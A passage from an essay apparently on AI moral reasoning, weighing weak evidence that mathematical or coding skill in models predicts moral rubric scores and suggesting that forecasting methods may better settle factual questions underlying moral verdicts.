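The little evidence available is discouraging. If good reasoning carried over from checkable subjects, models that do well in mathematics should also do well on moral rubrics. Chiu and colleagues compared models' moral rubric scores with their results on four benchmarks of mathematics, coding, general reasoning and user preference, and found correlations ranging from −0.25 to 0.22. This evidence is weak because the study covers only 14 models and relies on the same thinking traces that understated Gemini's performance. It also compares models, whereas Shulman's plan compares methods of reasoning.

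The plan looks stronger for the factual questions on which many moral verdicts depend. One such question is whether customers who refuse the insurer's microphones will end up paying more, and a forecasting method with a good record in tournaments deserves some trust on it. In the earlier example, condemnation of the scheme went from 30 to 90 percent depending on the answer, so a reliable forecast would settle much of the argument.
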